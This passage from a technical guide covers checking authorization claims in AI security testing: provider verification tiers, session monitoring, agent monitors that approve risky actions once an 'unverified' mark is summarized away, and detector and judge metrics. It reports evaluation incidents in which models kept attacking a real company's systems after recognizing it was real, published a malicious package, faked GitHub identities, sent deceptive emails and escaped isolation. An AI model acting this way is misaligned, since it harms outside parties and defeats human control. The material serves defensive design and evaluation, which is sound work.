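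| Employer | Business register, company email address | Whether the employer approved this work |
| Control of the target | A random code that the sender publishes on the site | Whether the sender has broken in, or whether the hosting company forbids the test |
| Signed scope | Confirmation from the client | Whether the client owns every system on the list |
| Past conduct | The account's earlier targets and actions | Whether someone else now uses the account |

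For the sign-up test, the most important evidence is that the sender controls the site. The service can check this by giving her a random code to publish at an agreed address on the site. The owner can do this in a few minutes without revealing who she is, but the flooder can't do it on someone else's site unless he has already broken in. A hired tester can ask the client to publish the code, which also shows that the client knows about the test.

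Documents need more care because the sender supplies them. If a scope document includes a phone number for the client, an accomplice of the sender may answer, so a reviewer should look up the client's number independently. Bug bounty rules are easier to check because companies publish them. For example, a reviewer could have confirmed from public rules that OpenAI had invited outside testers before the Hacktron break-in.

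Checking every request this way would be slow, and many honest people would give up. OpenAI and Anthropic instead check a person or an organization once and then relax some safeguards for that account.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added tiers for people who offer more proof. It announced the current two tiers that August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). By then, many defenders had been having their requests refused at high rates, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three, as *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

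| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized security assessments, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported vulnerabilities |
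| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

A higher tier can also give access to stronger models. On its own, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the more capable GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI requires the organization to be approved for Red. Red also includes access to the specialized model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

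Some work is prohibited in every tier. Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Under an older help page, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants could ask for access to exploitation work, which has defensive uses, but the ordinary application could not unlock ransomware development. OpenAI requires targets to be owned or authorized, and it also bars approved users from passing their access on to customers.

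These programs cover only part of what testers need. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards, so approval doesn't help someone who wants abusive text to test a moderation filter. The ban on denial-of-service attacks should not affect a load test that owners run on their own systems, but the load test script can be identical to an attack script, and a classifier may block both.

Individuals applying to Anthropic need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must name its leader, document the company's security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic prefers evidence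 it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

The GTG-1002 operators, who merely told Claude that they worked for security firms, would have had to produce such evidence. But applicants still vouch for themselves that each test was approved in advance. Neither company describes contacting the owner of every target, so a dishonest employee of an approved firm could use the model against a stranger's server.

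Even so, a one-time check can help a lot. Suppose 10,000 people want exploit code and 100 of them intend harm. If a program approves 90 percent of the honest applicants and 5 percent of the harmful ones, it admits 8,910 honest people and 5 harmful ones. Helping everyone it admits is worthwhile as long as the harm from one misuse is less than 1,782 times the benefit of one honest use. Without the check, helping all 10,000 is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 99 times the benefit.

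These approval rates are invented, and neither company gives real ones. The five who get through may also be more dangerous than the average harmful sender, since they were organized enough to pass.

### Mistakes and appeals

In April 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a developer changes code. Claude Code blocked the request and directed him to the application form, as he recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning and approved that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying the longer reviews.

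Approval does not always take effect on its own. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and some products also require the user to switch them on for a request. On business accounts, Anthropic usually requires an administrator to assign access to particular workspaces or roles. Both companies warn that their systems may still block approved users' legitimate work.

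Applicants have little recourse after a rejection. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. At OpenAI, support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to game, but honest applicants can't correct an error if they don't know what it was.

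OpenAI has made at least one such error. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologized, but those users had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Verification requires people to hand over sensitive information before they can do ordinary professional work. Individual applicants to OpenAI's program go through a government ID check and bank-style know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, expects identity checks to improve security but possibly reduce usability and access.

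Providers can reply that most people never need to apply. Anthropic keeps code review and fixing known flaws open to everyone. That is enough for a developer checking her own code, but it doesn't help a malware analyst who wants to stay anonymous because criminals might retaliate. In some cases, a provider could ask for less by confirming that the person controls the target instead of checking their identity.

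Independent researchers and students also get less access than companies. They can apply only for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, neither of which is meant for the most advanced offensive work. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key. It does not offer the program in every region. Access can also depend on the product. In an undated forum thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of the code editor Cursor learned that only enterprise teams could get Anthropic's program in the editor.

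There is a reasonable case for stricter limits on individuals, because an organization has a reputation to lose and a colleague can confirm what an employee is doing. Anthropic also lets smaller testing firms qualify by showing, among other things, a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent job. A university can apply as an organization too.

A teenager learning to attack deliberately vulnerable machines has none of these options. A provider could still help by running the practice machines itself, because it would then know the target wasn't real.

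Some organizations face barriers to approval that better paperwork can't remove. In October, Anthropic said it considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access, and whether the applicant's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. An honest defender may therefore be unable to get approval because of the country it operates in.

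Stolen accounts are harder to guard against because the thief gets the access that the victim was approved for. OpenAI's hardware-key rule means a stolen password isn't enough to sign in. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires sign-in methods that resist phishing, devices that the organization controls, and background checks. Organizations must also replace API keys, the codes that programs use to sign in, at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

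These rules protect only the accounts they cover. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) describes how unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model after a chain of breaches at outside suppliers. Strict sign-in rules can also hurt honest users, because someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account.

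### Watching an account over time

Monitoring can catch misuse that a one-time check misses, including by someone using stolen access or an approved tester who exceeds their permission. It works best when the provider knows what work to expect. In a September 2026 approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic said it had adjusted the safeguards for the uses the applicant described. If an applicant described malware analysis and then asks for phishing pages, a monitor can compare the request with the application.

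A monitor checking a penetration tester's work should pay more attention to the target than to the technique. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, explains that existing classifiers flag most of the legitimate attacks in the company's evaluations, which makes the real problems hard to find. A penetration test will constantly set off an attack detector. An attack on an address outside the agreed scope is much rarer, and it is worth checking even if the technique is routine.

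The provider can link the parts of a task split across sessions by recording the target, action and stated purpose after each one. One session might map a company's network, another test its passwords and a third copy its customer records. Each of these could be part of an honest test, but a fourth session that sorts the records by resale value could not. The combined record shows this even if the user's only request in the fourth session is "sort this file".

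Linking sessions across accounts is less certain. A shared payment card or unusual server address is fairly good evidence that two accounts belong together. A shared network address is poor evidence, because a whole university may use the same one. Providers disclose little about how they make these links or how often they get them wrong, so outsiders can't judge how well the method works.

False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor wrongly flags an honest user's account on 0.1 percent of working days, and the errors are independent, the account has about a 22 percent chance of at least one flag over 250 days (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). A flag should therefore lead to a review or a question about the target before anyone loses access.

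All of this requires storing data, which testers have good reason not to want. Their conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who stole the provider's records could learn how to break into those clients' systems. Anthropic nevertheless requires data retention by default to detect misuse. Amazon Bedrock, through which some customers use Claude, does not yet support human review of automated flags, so the program is available there only to organizations with an exemption from retention.

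Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from approval. It lets projects use zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber only after they set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

A provider could compromise by deleting the text of conversations early and keeping only the short record of targets and actions. The record would still reveal many mismatches, but if the program that wrote it described a session incorrectly, no one could check it against the original text.

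### Claims that pass between agents

Agents raise a different problem, because a claim of permission can pass through several programs before one of them acts on it. For example, a planning agent proposes an action, a second model summarizes the proposal, a third shortens the summary for storage, and a monitor then approves or refuses the action. The monitor receives only the last version, so a note that the permission was unverified reaches it only if every rewrite keeps that note.

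Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when the warning disappears. The main experiment used 40 workplace actions that would be fine with confirmed permission but risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. It also included 16 harmless requests, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. Each monitor saw every action in four versions:

- with no claim of permission
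- with a claim marked as unverified
- with the same claim after removal of the mark
- with the claim marked as verified

Eleven models served as monitors. Nine were open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-4o mini. For the open-weight models, Hu used the probability that the model would answer "approve" rather than "refuse". The table gives the average approval of risky actions for six of the monitors, in percent.

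| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the mark raised approval from 5 to 60 percent on Llama and from 9 to 98 percent on Qwen2.5 14B. Both models then treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5 3B approved 4 percent of the actions without a claim but 99.4 percent with one, even when the text said that nobody had verified it.

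Removing the "unverified" mark also removed the attribution of the claim to the planning agent, so the comparison changed slightly more than the mark. Hu therefore tested other wordings, and attribution alone clearly did not have the same effect. For Qwen2.5 14B, approval was 87 percent when the wording noted only that the requester had reported the permission, compared with 16 percent for the word "unverified".

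Hu then added claims to existing safety tests. An unsupported claim that a supervisor had authorized the request raised average approval across nine open models from 15.6 to 29.8 percent on 754 harmful prompts from WildGuard. The average rose from 53.0 to 73.5 percent on 250 unsafe agent actions from ATBench.

Approval of WildGuard's harmless prompts also rose, from about 51 to 73 percent averaged across the same models, so the claim made the monitors more permissive in general. The low starting rate also suggests that the test is poorly suited to chat prompts. The monitors had to assess whether each request was safe and authorized, but a request to explain photosynthesis doesn't normally need authorization.

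These results are the opposite of those in the chat studies described earlier, where authorization claims often increased refusals. The monitor's instructions may explain the difference. A chatbot may treat the very presence of such a claim as suspicious, whereas a monitor instructed to check for authorization may accept the claim as proof.

### How summaries lose the warning

Models can drop the warning even when there is no attacker. Hu had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, label 60 summaries and 250 shortened memory notes without knowing which model had written them. Between 10 and 13 percent of the summaries lost the warning completely. Between 36 and 90 percent of the notes lost it, depending on the model that wrote them.

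In a test of the whole chain, one small model summarized the claim, another shortened it for memory, and a separate monitor decided whether to approve risky actions. The monitor approved 0 to 5 percent of them with the mark in place, and 57 to 81 percent after the claim had passed through the chain.

The mark also made the monitors more likely to reject any request, including harmless ones. With the mark in place, the three monitors in this test rejected 47 to 100 percent of the harmless requests, with Qwen2.5 14B rejecting all of them. After the chain, they rejected none. A builder who only kept the mark in the text would therefore block a lot of ordinary work.

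When Hu replaced the small summarizer with Llama 3.1 8B, the summaries kept the wording about verification 98 percent of the time, but two monitors still approved 43 and 48 percent of the risky actions. The summaries tended to put the permission first and the warning at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the permission.

Telling the monitor to accept only verified permission removed the effect in two Qwen models, increased it in a smaller one, and made Llama refuse many harmless requests whose permission was marked as verified.

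### Keeping the status out of the text

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim and having the monitor read that data directly before it approves an action. Hu did not build or test such a system, but did test a simpler version, a labelled data field inside the text that the summarizer rewrites. This was unreliable. One summarizer preserved the field's meaning in at least 85 percent of cases and another in only 10 percent.

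The status should therefore be kept in a separate record that the models can't edit. For the sign-up test, the record might hold the site's address, the permitted action, the way the service confirmed control of the site and an expiry date. Ordinary software would compare each action with the record before the agent carries it out. If no record exists, or if the address or date doesn't match, the software would treat the permission as unconfirmed, regardless of any claim in the text. Only the part of the service that verifies claims should be able to create a record. Otherwise, an attacker could mark their own claim as verified.

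The exact percentages may not apply to deployed systems, which use different instructions and thresholds. Most of the monitors were small open models, Hu wrote the 56 main actions by hand, and the end-to-end test used only three monitors. But the argument for a separate record doesn't depend on these figures, because a monitor that reads only the final text can't recover a warning that an earlier model deleted.

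### A test that reached a real company

A permission record can be correct while the description of the setting is wrong. This happened in the Irregular evaluation described earlier. No one had lied about running a test, but models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked the real site that shared the fictional target's name.

Anthropic discovered its part after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and described it in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and then found the real one online. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The instructions had said the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both believed this because of a misunderstanding between them.

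In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but kept attacking. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The false premise is a better explanation for how the attacks began than for why they continued.

Irregular had checked the fictional name when it designed the evaluation, but missed the real domain because few people knew of it. According to Irregular, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Anthropic adds that the instructions didn't limit where the model could look. When the model couldn't reach the first address, it looked for another.

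In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry after noting that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It had wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates and because the computers' clocks were set to 2026. The authorities and the date were genuine, and 15 real systems ran the package.

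A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped after identifying the company it had broken into as real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress in newer models but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

In a test that began on July 25, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. It told them which networks they could attack and which systems were out of scope but, according to OpenAI, didn't explain how they could use the wider internet. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Models created fake identities on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute noticed unusual data transfers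 on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour.

### Checking the target and its isolation

Both incidents could have stopped at the network, whatever the models believed. Before an agent runs an attack in a supposed test environment, the operator can take these steps:

1. Look up every target name and compare the resulting addresses with a list of the test's own machines.
2. Try to reach an outside website from inside the environment, and repeat the attempt through every other route, such as software registries and proxy servers.
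3. Block all traffic to addresses that aren't on the list.
4. Watch the connections during the run, and stop it if the agent tries to reach anything else.

Irregular now recommends doing the lookup immediately before each run. People register new domains all the time, so a name that was unused when engineers wrote the test may belong to someone a month later. The reserved names described earlier protect only targets that the operator specifies, so they wouldn't have stopped the model that published the package.

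Live monitoring matters because the errors were rare and came late. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, so a short trial run would almost certainly have missed them.

If a test needs internet access, the operator can allow particular download sites and block the rest. Even a strict block can fail. In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment. So any connection monitor should run outside the environment, where the agent can't reach it.

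A service can apply the same checks to an unknown sender who says a target is only a simulation. It can run the agent in its own closed environment, or allow connections only to addresses the sender has proved she controls. If the claim is false, the script fails to connect, and the service does not have to decide whether the sender was lying or mistaken.

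## Measuring whether the detector works

A service that combines classifiers, reviewers and ownership checks still needs to measure how many disguised requests get through and how many honest testers it stops. To do this, the builder runs the detector on requests with known labels and counts four outcomes: disguised requests caught, disguised requests missed, honest requests allowed and honest requests stopped.

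| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | True positive (TP) | Miss (FN) |
| Legitimate request | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The main measures are ratios of these counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all requests

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when disguised requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is disguised, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate.

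### The effect of a low base rate

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are disguised. A detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate flags 900 disguised requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3 percent, so about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

A second stage can then examine the flagged requests. If it keeps 95 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones, 855 true flags and about 500 false ones remain. Precision rises to 63 percent, but recall falls to 85.5 percent because the second stage clears 45 disguised requests. The builder has to measure this stage on requests that the first stage flagged, which are harder to tell apart than requests in a random sample.

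For a base rate *b*, the general formula is

precision = recall × *b* / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

With the same two stages, precision changes greatly with the base rate:

| Disguised requests per million | Precision after one stage | Precision after two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 95% |

On a test set in which half the requests are disguised, the first stage alone would have 98.9 percent precision. A precision figure is therefore meaningful only when reported with the base rate used to calculate it.

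A service that checks both prompts and answers also needs to measure the pass rate, the share of harmful samples that neither check flags. Xin and colleagues measured this for an attack that uses a language model to keep refining its prompts. With Mistral 7B as the target, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 71 percent of the prompts and 34 percent of the answers. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, 19 percent of the samples would pass both (0.29 × 0.66). The actual pass rate was 28 percent, and 29 percent passed the prompt check alone, so checking the answers caught almost nothing that checking the prompts had missed.

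### False positives among genuine testers

If genuine testers send 1 percent of the traffic and the detector blocks 40 percent of their requests, those errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, but they would make up about 4,000 of the 9,990 false flags in the example above. The detector could therefore meet a 1 percent target while wrongly blocking many requests from the people most likely to mention a test.

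The builder should calculate a separate false-flag rate for genuine testers, using requests from sanctioned exercises, verified accounts and volunteers who do this work. If the detector flags none of *n* such requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A claim that the rate is below 1 percent therefore requires about 300 requests without a false flag.

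Testing a detector on plain harmless requests can't replace testing it on harmless requests with jailbreak-style wording. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for moderating content and detecting attacks. Ministral 3B, a small general model, wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of plain harmless requests but 29.3 percent of those with jailbreak-style wording. On harmless requests with jailbreak-style wording, the median false positive rate was 14.2 percent for general models and 50.4 percent for dedicated attack detectors. Lakera Guard, a dedicated detector, caught 95.3 percent of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9 percent of these harmless requests.

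Some of these requests used appeals to authority or hypothetical settings, and others used codes, pictures made of text characters or unrelated filler. The results show that unusual framing can cause many false flags, but they don't give a rate for ordinary testing claims. Waibl and colleagues also left out real traffic, multi-turn conversations and attacks optimized against a particular system.

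### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Scores can also depend on whether the prompts were already public. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 written for the study. Of the new prompts, 47 had a research framing and 28 a business framing, often involving security work. These prompts resemble disguised test requests more closely than most jailbreak collections do.

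Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3 percent, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, 6.5 points. Young suggests that guard models may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the prompts, and recommends using generalization as the main measure of quality.

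The accuracy gap is a misleading measure of generalization because the two sets have very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed everything would be 38 percent accurate on the public prompts and 7 percent accurate on the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points.

Recall avoids this problem because it counts only harmful prompts. Young does not report recall for each set, but it can be calculated from the published totals. The ranges below cover every possible number of correct answers on the ten harmless new prompts.

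| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard and the larger Granite model caught a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts than of the old ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's recall barely changed, so its 26-point gap in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The smaller Granite model had a small gap, but it classified only about half of the harmful prompts and two-thirds of the harmless ones correctly, so a service would gain little by choosing it for its consistency.

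These calculations use Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The study's list of sources adds up to 610 harmless prompts, but its counts by category match the totals.

The labels are another difficulty, because the study counts refusal as correct for some prompts whose answers would mainly help defenders. One in the research group, presented as a case study, asks how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Another, in the business group, asks about ways to detect gradual damage to machinery. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, with a kappa of 0.89, but people can consistently apply a rule that another service would reject.

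Part of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about what to allow. If 45 of the 135 new prompts marked for refusal were legitimate and Qwen3Guard allowed all of them, its accuracy on the new set would be 65 percent instead of 34 percent. This example is hypothetical, because nobody has published a second set of labels. To interpret the score, a builder has to read the prompts and compare their labels with the service's own rules.

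The new set is also small. Young gives its margin of error as 8.2 points, which is more than the smaller Granite model's gap. Ten harmless prompts are far too few to measure false positives, because a guard that flags 26 percent of such prompts would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the ten.

Young found two practical problems that a builder should also check for. Two guard models sometimes replied to the prompt instead of classifying it, one in 11.1 percent of its responses and the other in 13.6 percent. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent depending on the instruction template. The test should therefore use the same instructions as the live service, and the builder should decide beforehand how to count a response without a verdict.

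### Judging harm by the answer

A harmful request that the detector misses does harm only if the sender gets something useful, so the builder should also run the full service and examine its answers. Counting every answer without a refusal as harmful is easy, but it can greatly exaggerate the harm.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score an answer by whether it refuses and, if not, by how specific and convincing it is. A language model rates the last two qualities from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

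score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal is coded as 1, which sets the whole score to 0. If the model doesn't refuse and its answer is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.625. A vague answer can also score 0, even if the model doesn't refuse.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compares several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the 17 jailbreak methods in the wrong order. This is partly because many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so a model may stop refusing without giving useful help.

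Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an extreme disagreement between two measures of attack success. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three open models. The attack succeeded 96.0 percent of the time by the refusal-phrase measure, but only 2.7 percent of the time when a Qwen3 model judged the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one of the open models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

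A false load test written in ordinary English probably reduces the quality of the answer much less, so a builder should not expect most successful attacks to produce useless answers. How convincing code looks isn't enough evidence either way, but the builder can run the script in a closed environment and check whether it registers accounts on a site the sender was not supposed to reach. A script that works only on the sender's test copy is a good result for the service, even though the model did not refuse.

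The same examination is useful for genuine requests. An honest tester who receives a polite but useless answer has effectively been refused, and a count of refusals will miss such cases.

### Checking an automated judge against people

There are usually too many answers for people to read, so a language model has to score them, and the builder then has to check its scores. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini on 200 answers, 100 that it had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. Two people labelled all 200 without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels or which model had written each answer. GPT-4o-mini matched their final labels 93 percent of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe answers that it had labelled safe.

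That agreement rate applies to a sample with equal numbers of answers the judge labeled safe and unsafe. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, warns that agreement in such a sample does not represent agreement across all answers. Suppose the judge in the example labels 1,000 of 10,000 answers unsafe and makes errors at the same rates as in the check. About 990 of those 1,000 are unsafe, as are about 1,170 of the 9,000 it labels safe. The true share of unsafe answers is then 21.6 percent, rather than the 10 percent the judge labeled unsafe, and the judge has found fewer than half of them.

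Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the judge's total with a formula originally made for medical tests. Applied to harmful answers, it is

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the judge's recall, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it labels harmless. If a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity labels 12 percent of answers harmful, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2 percent. The builder needs human labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and should report a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled answers.

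The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60 percent, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of 2 percentage points in the judge's rate becomes an error of 10 points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also shows that reusing one model's calibration for another can reverse a comparison between them. In one test on biology questions, the same judge's denominator was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A builder comparing two versions of a service should therefore have people label answers from both.

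The labelled answers should include replies to disguised requests. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, compared automated judges' verdicts with reference labels in several categories of harm. Disagreement with the labels increased in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category when the queries were reworded or otherwise transformed.

Using several judges doesn't remove the need for people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests and found that the judges were little better than chance, and sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The sample was difficult because another judge had already flagged every answer, so the result does not apply to easy refusals.

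People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. On one distinction between types of answer in MUSE, the judge's kappa with human labels was 0.61, while the kappa between two people was 0.56. When people disagree that much, clearer instructions may help more than a better judge.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

If the detector's score is a correct probability, the threshold for flagging a request should be

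cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

This has the same form as the earlier limit on the share of harmful senders. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 0.5 percent.

Scores from a balanced training set are far too high for real traffic, where disguised requests are rarer. For example, if the four-cell design contains equal numbers of disguised and legitimate requests, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is disguised. In traffic with one disguised request for every 999 legitimate ones, those odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 percent. That is enough for a flag if missing a disguised request is 200 times as bad as flagging a legitimate one, but not if it is 50 times as bad, because the threshold is then about 2 percent.

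The builder can also try several thresholds on labelled requests and add up the penalties for errors at each one. In this invented example, the service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them disguised, and each false flag carries a penalty of 1 unit.

| Threshold | Misses | False flags | Total if a miss costs 50 | Total if a miss costs 200 | Total if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
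| Low | 50 | 29,970 | 32,470 | 39,970 | 54,970 |
| Medium | 100 | 9,990 | 14,990 | 29,990 | 59,990 |
| High | 250 | 1,998 | 14,498 | 51,998 | 126,998 |

The high threshold is narrowly best when a miss is given a weight of 50, the medium one when the weight is 200 and the low one when it is 500. Nobody knows the right weights precisely, so the builder should check whether a reasonable change in them would change which threshold is best. If it would, the people responsible for the service should make the decision openly instead of leaving it to whoever tunes the classifier.

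A false flag that triggers a second automated check may delay the sender by a few seconds, but one that triggers a refusal can stop a day's work, so refusing needs a much higher threshold.

### Testing with people who adapt

A fixed test set can't show what happens when a sender gets a refusal and tries again. When Xin and colleagues adjusted the attack described earlier to OpenAI's moderation service, it regained most of its success. A builder needs a similar test with people, who can invent new explanations as well as new wording.

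The result depends heavily on how many attempts are made. If attempts are independent, a detector that catches 90 percent of them will still let at least one of ten through about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are seldom independent. Repeating the same text doesn't help against a classifier that always gives it the same score, but someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this figure suggests. Ten attempts would also produce an average of nine flags on the account, so the test should include whatever monitoring the live service uses.

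A sender can sometimes get a harmful answer by repeating the same request, because a model's answers vary randomly. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without rewording them. Their StrongREJECT-based judge found no successes when the model gave one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these successes may be the judge's errors, because checking 100 answers gives it more chances to mistake a failure for a success. The researchers also found that changing the number of attempts and the way two attacks searched for a wording could reverse which attack ranked higher, so a builder comparing detectors should test them under the same limits.

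To test how well the detector catches false testing claims, the builder can ask each participant to obtain a prohibited result, such as a script that works on an outside site set up for the exercise. Participants should see what a real sender would see, including refusals and questions, but not the detector's scores. Some should know how the detector works, because former employees and patient attackers may know too. The report should give the share of prohibited results participants obtained after one, ten and fifty attempts, and the number of flags each account received.

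Genuine testers should take part under the same conditions. If they need five attempts to get help with their own site and the attackers need six, getting help depends mostly on persistence. After the builder fixes the weaknesses, new participants should repeat the test, because reusing wording that succeeded in the last round shows only whether the service now recognizes that wording.

### Checks after release

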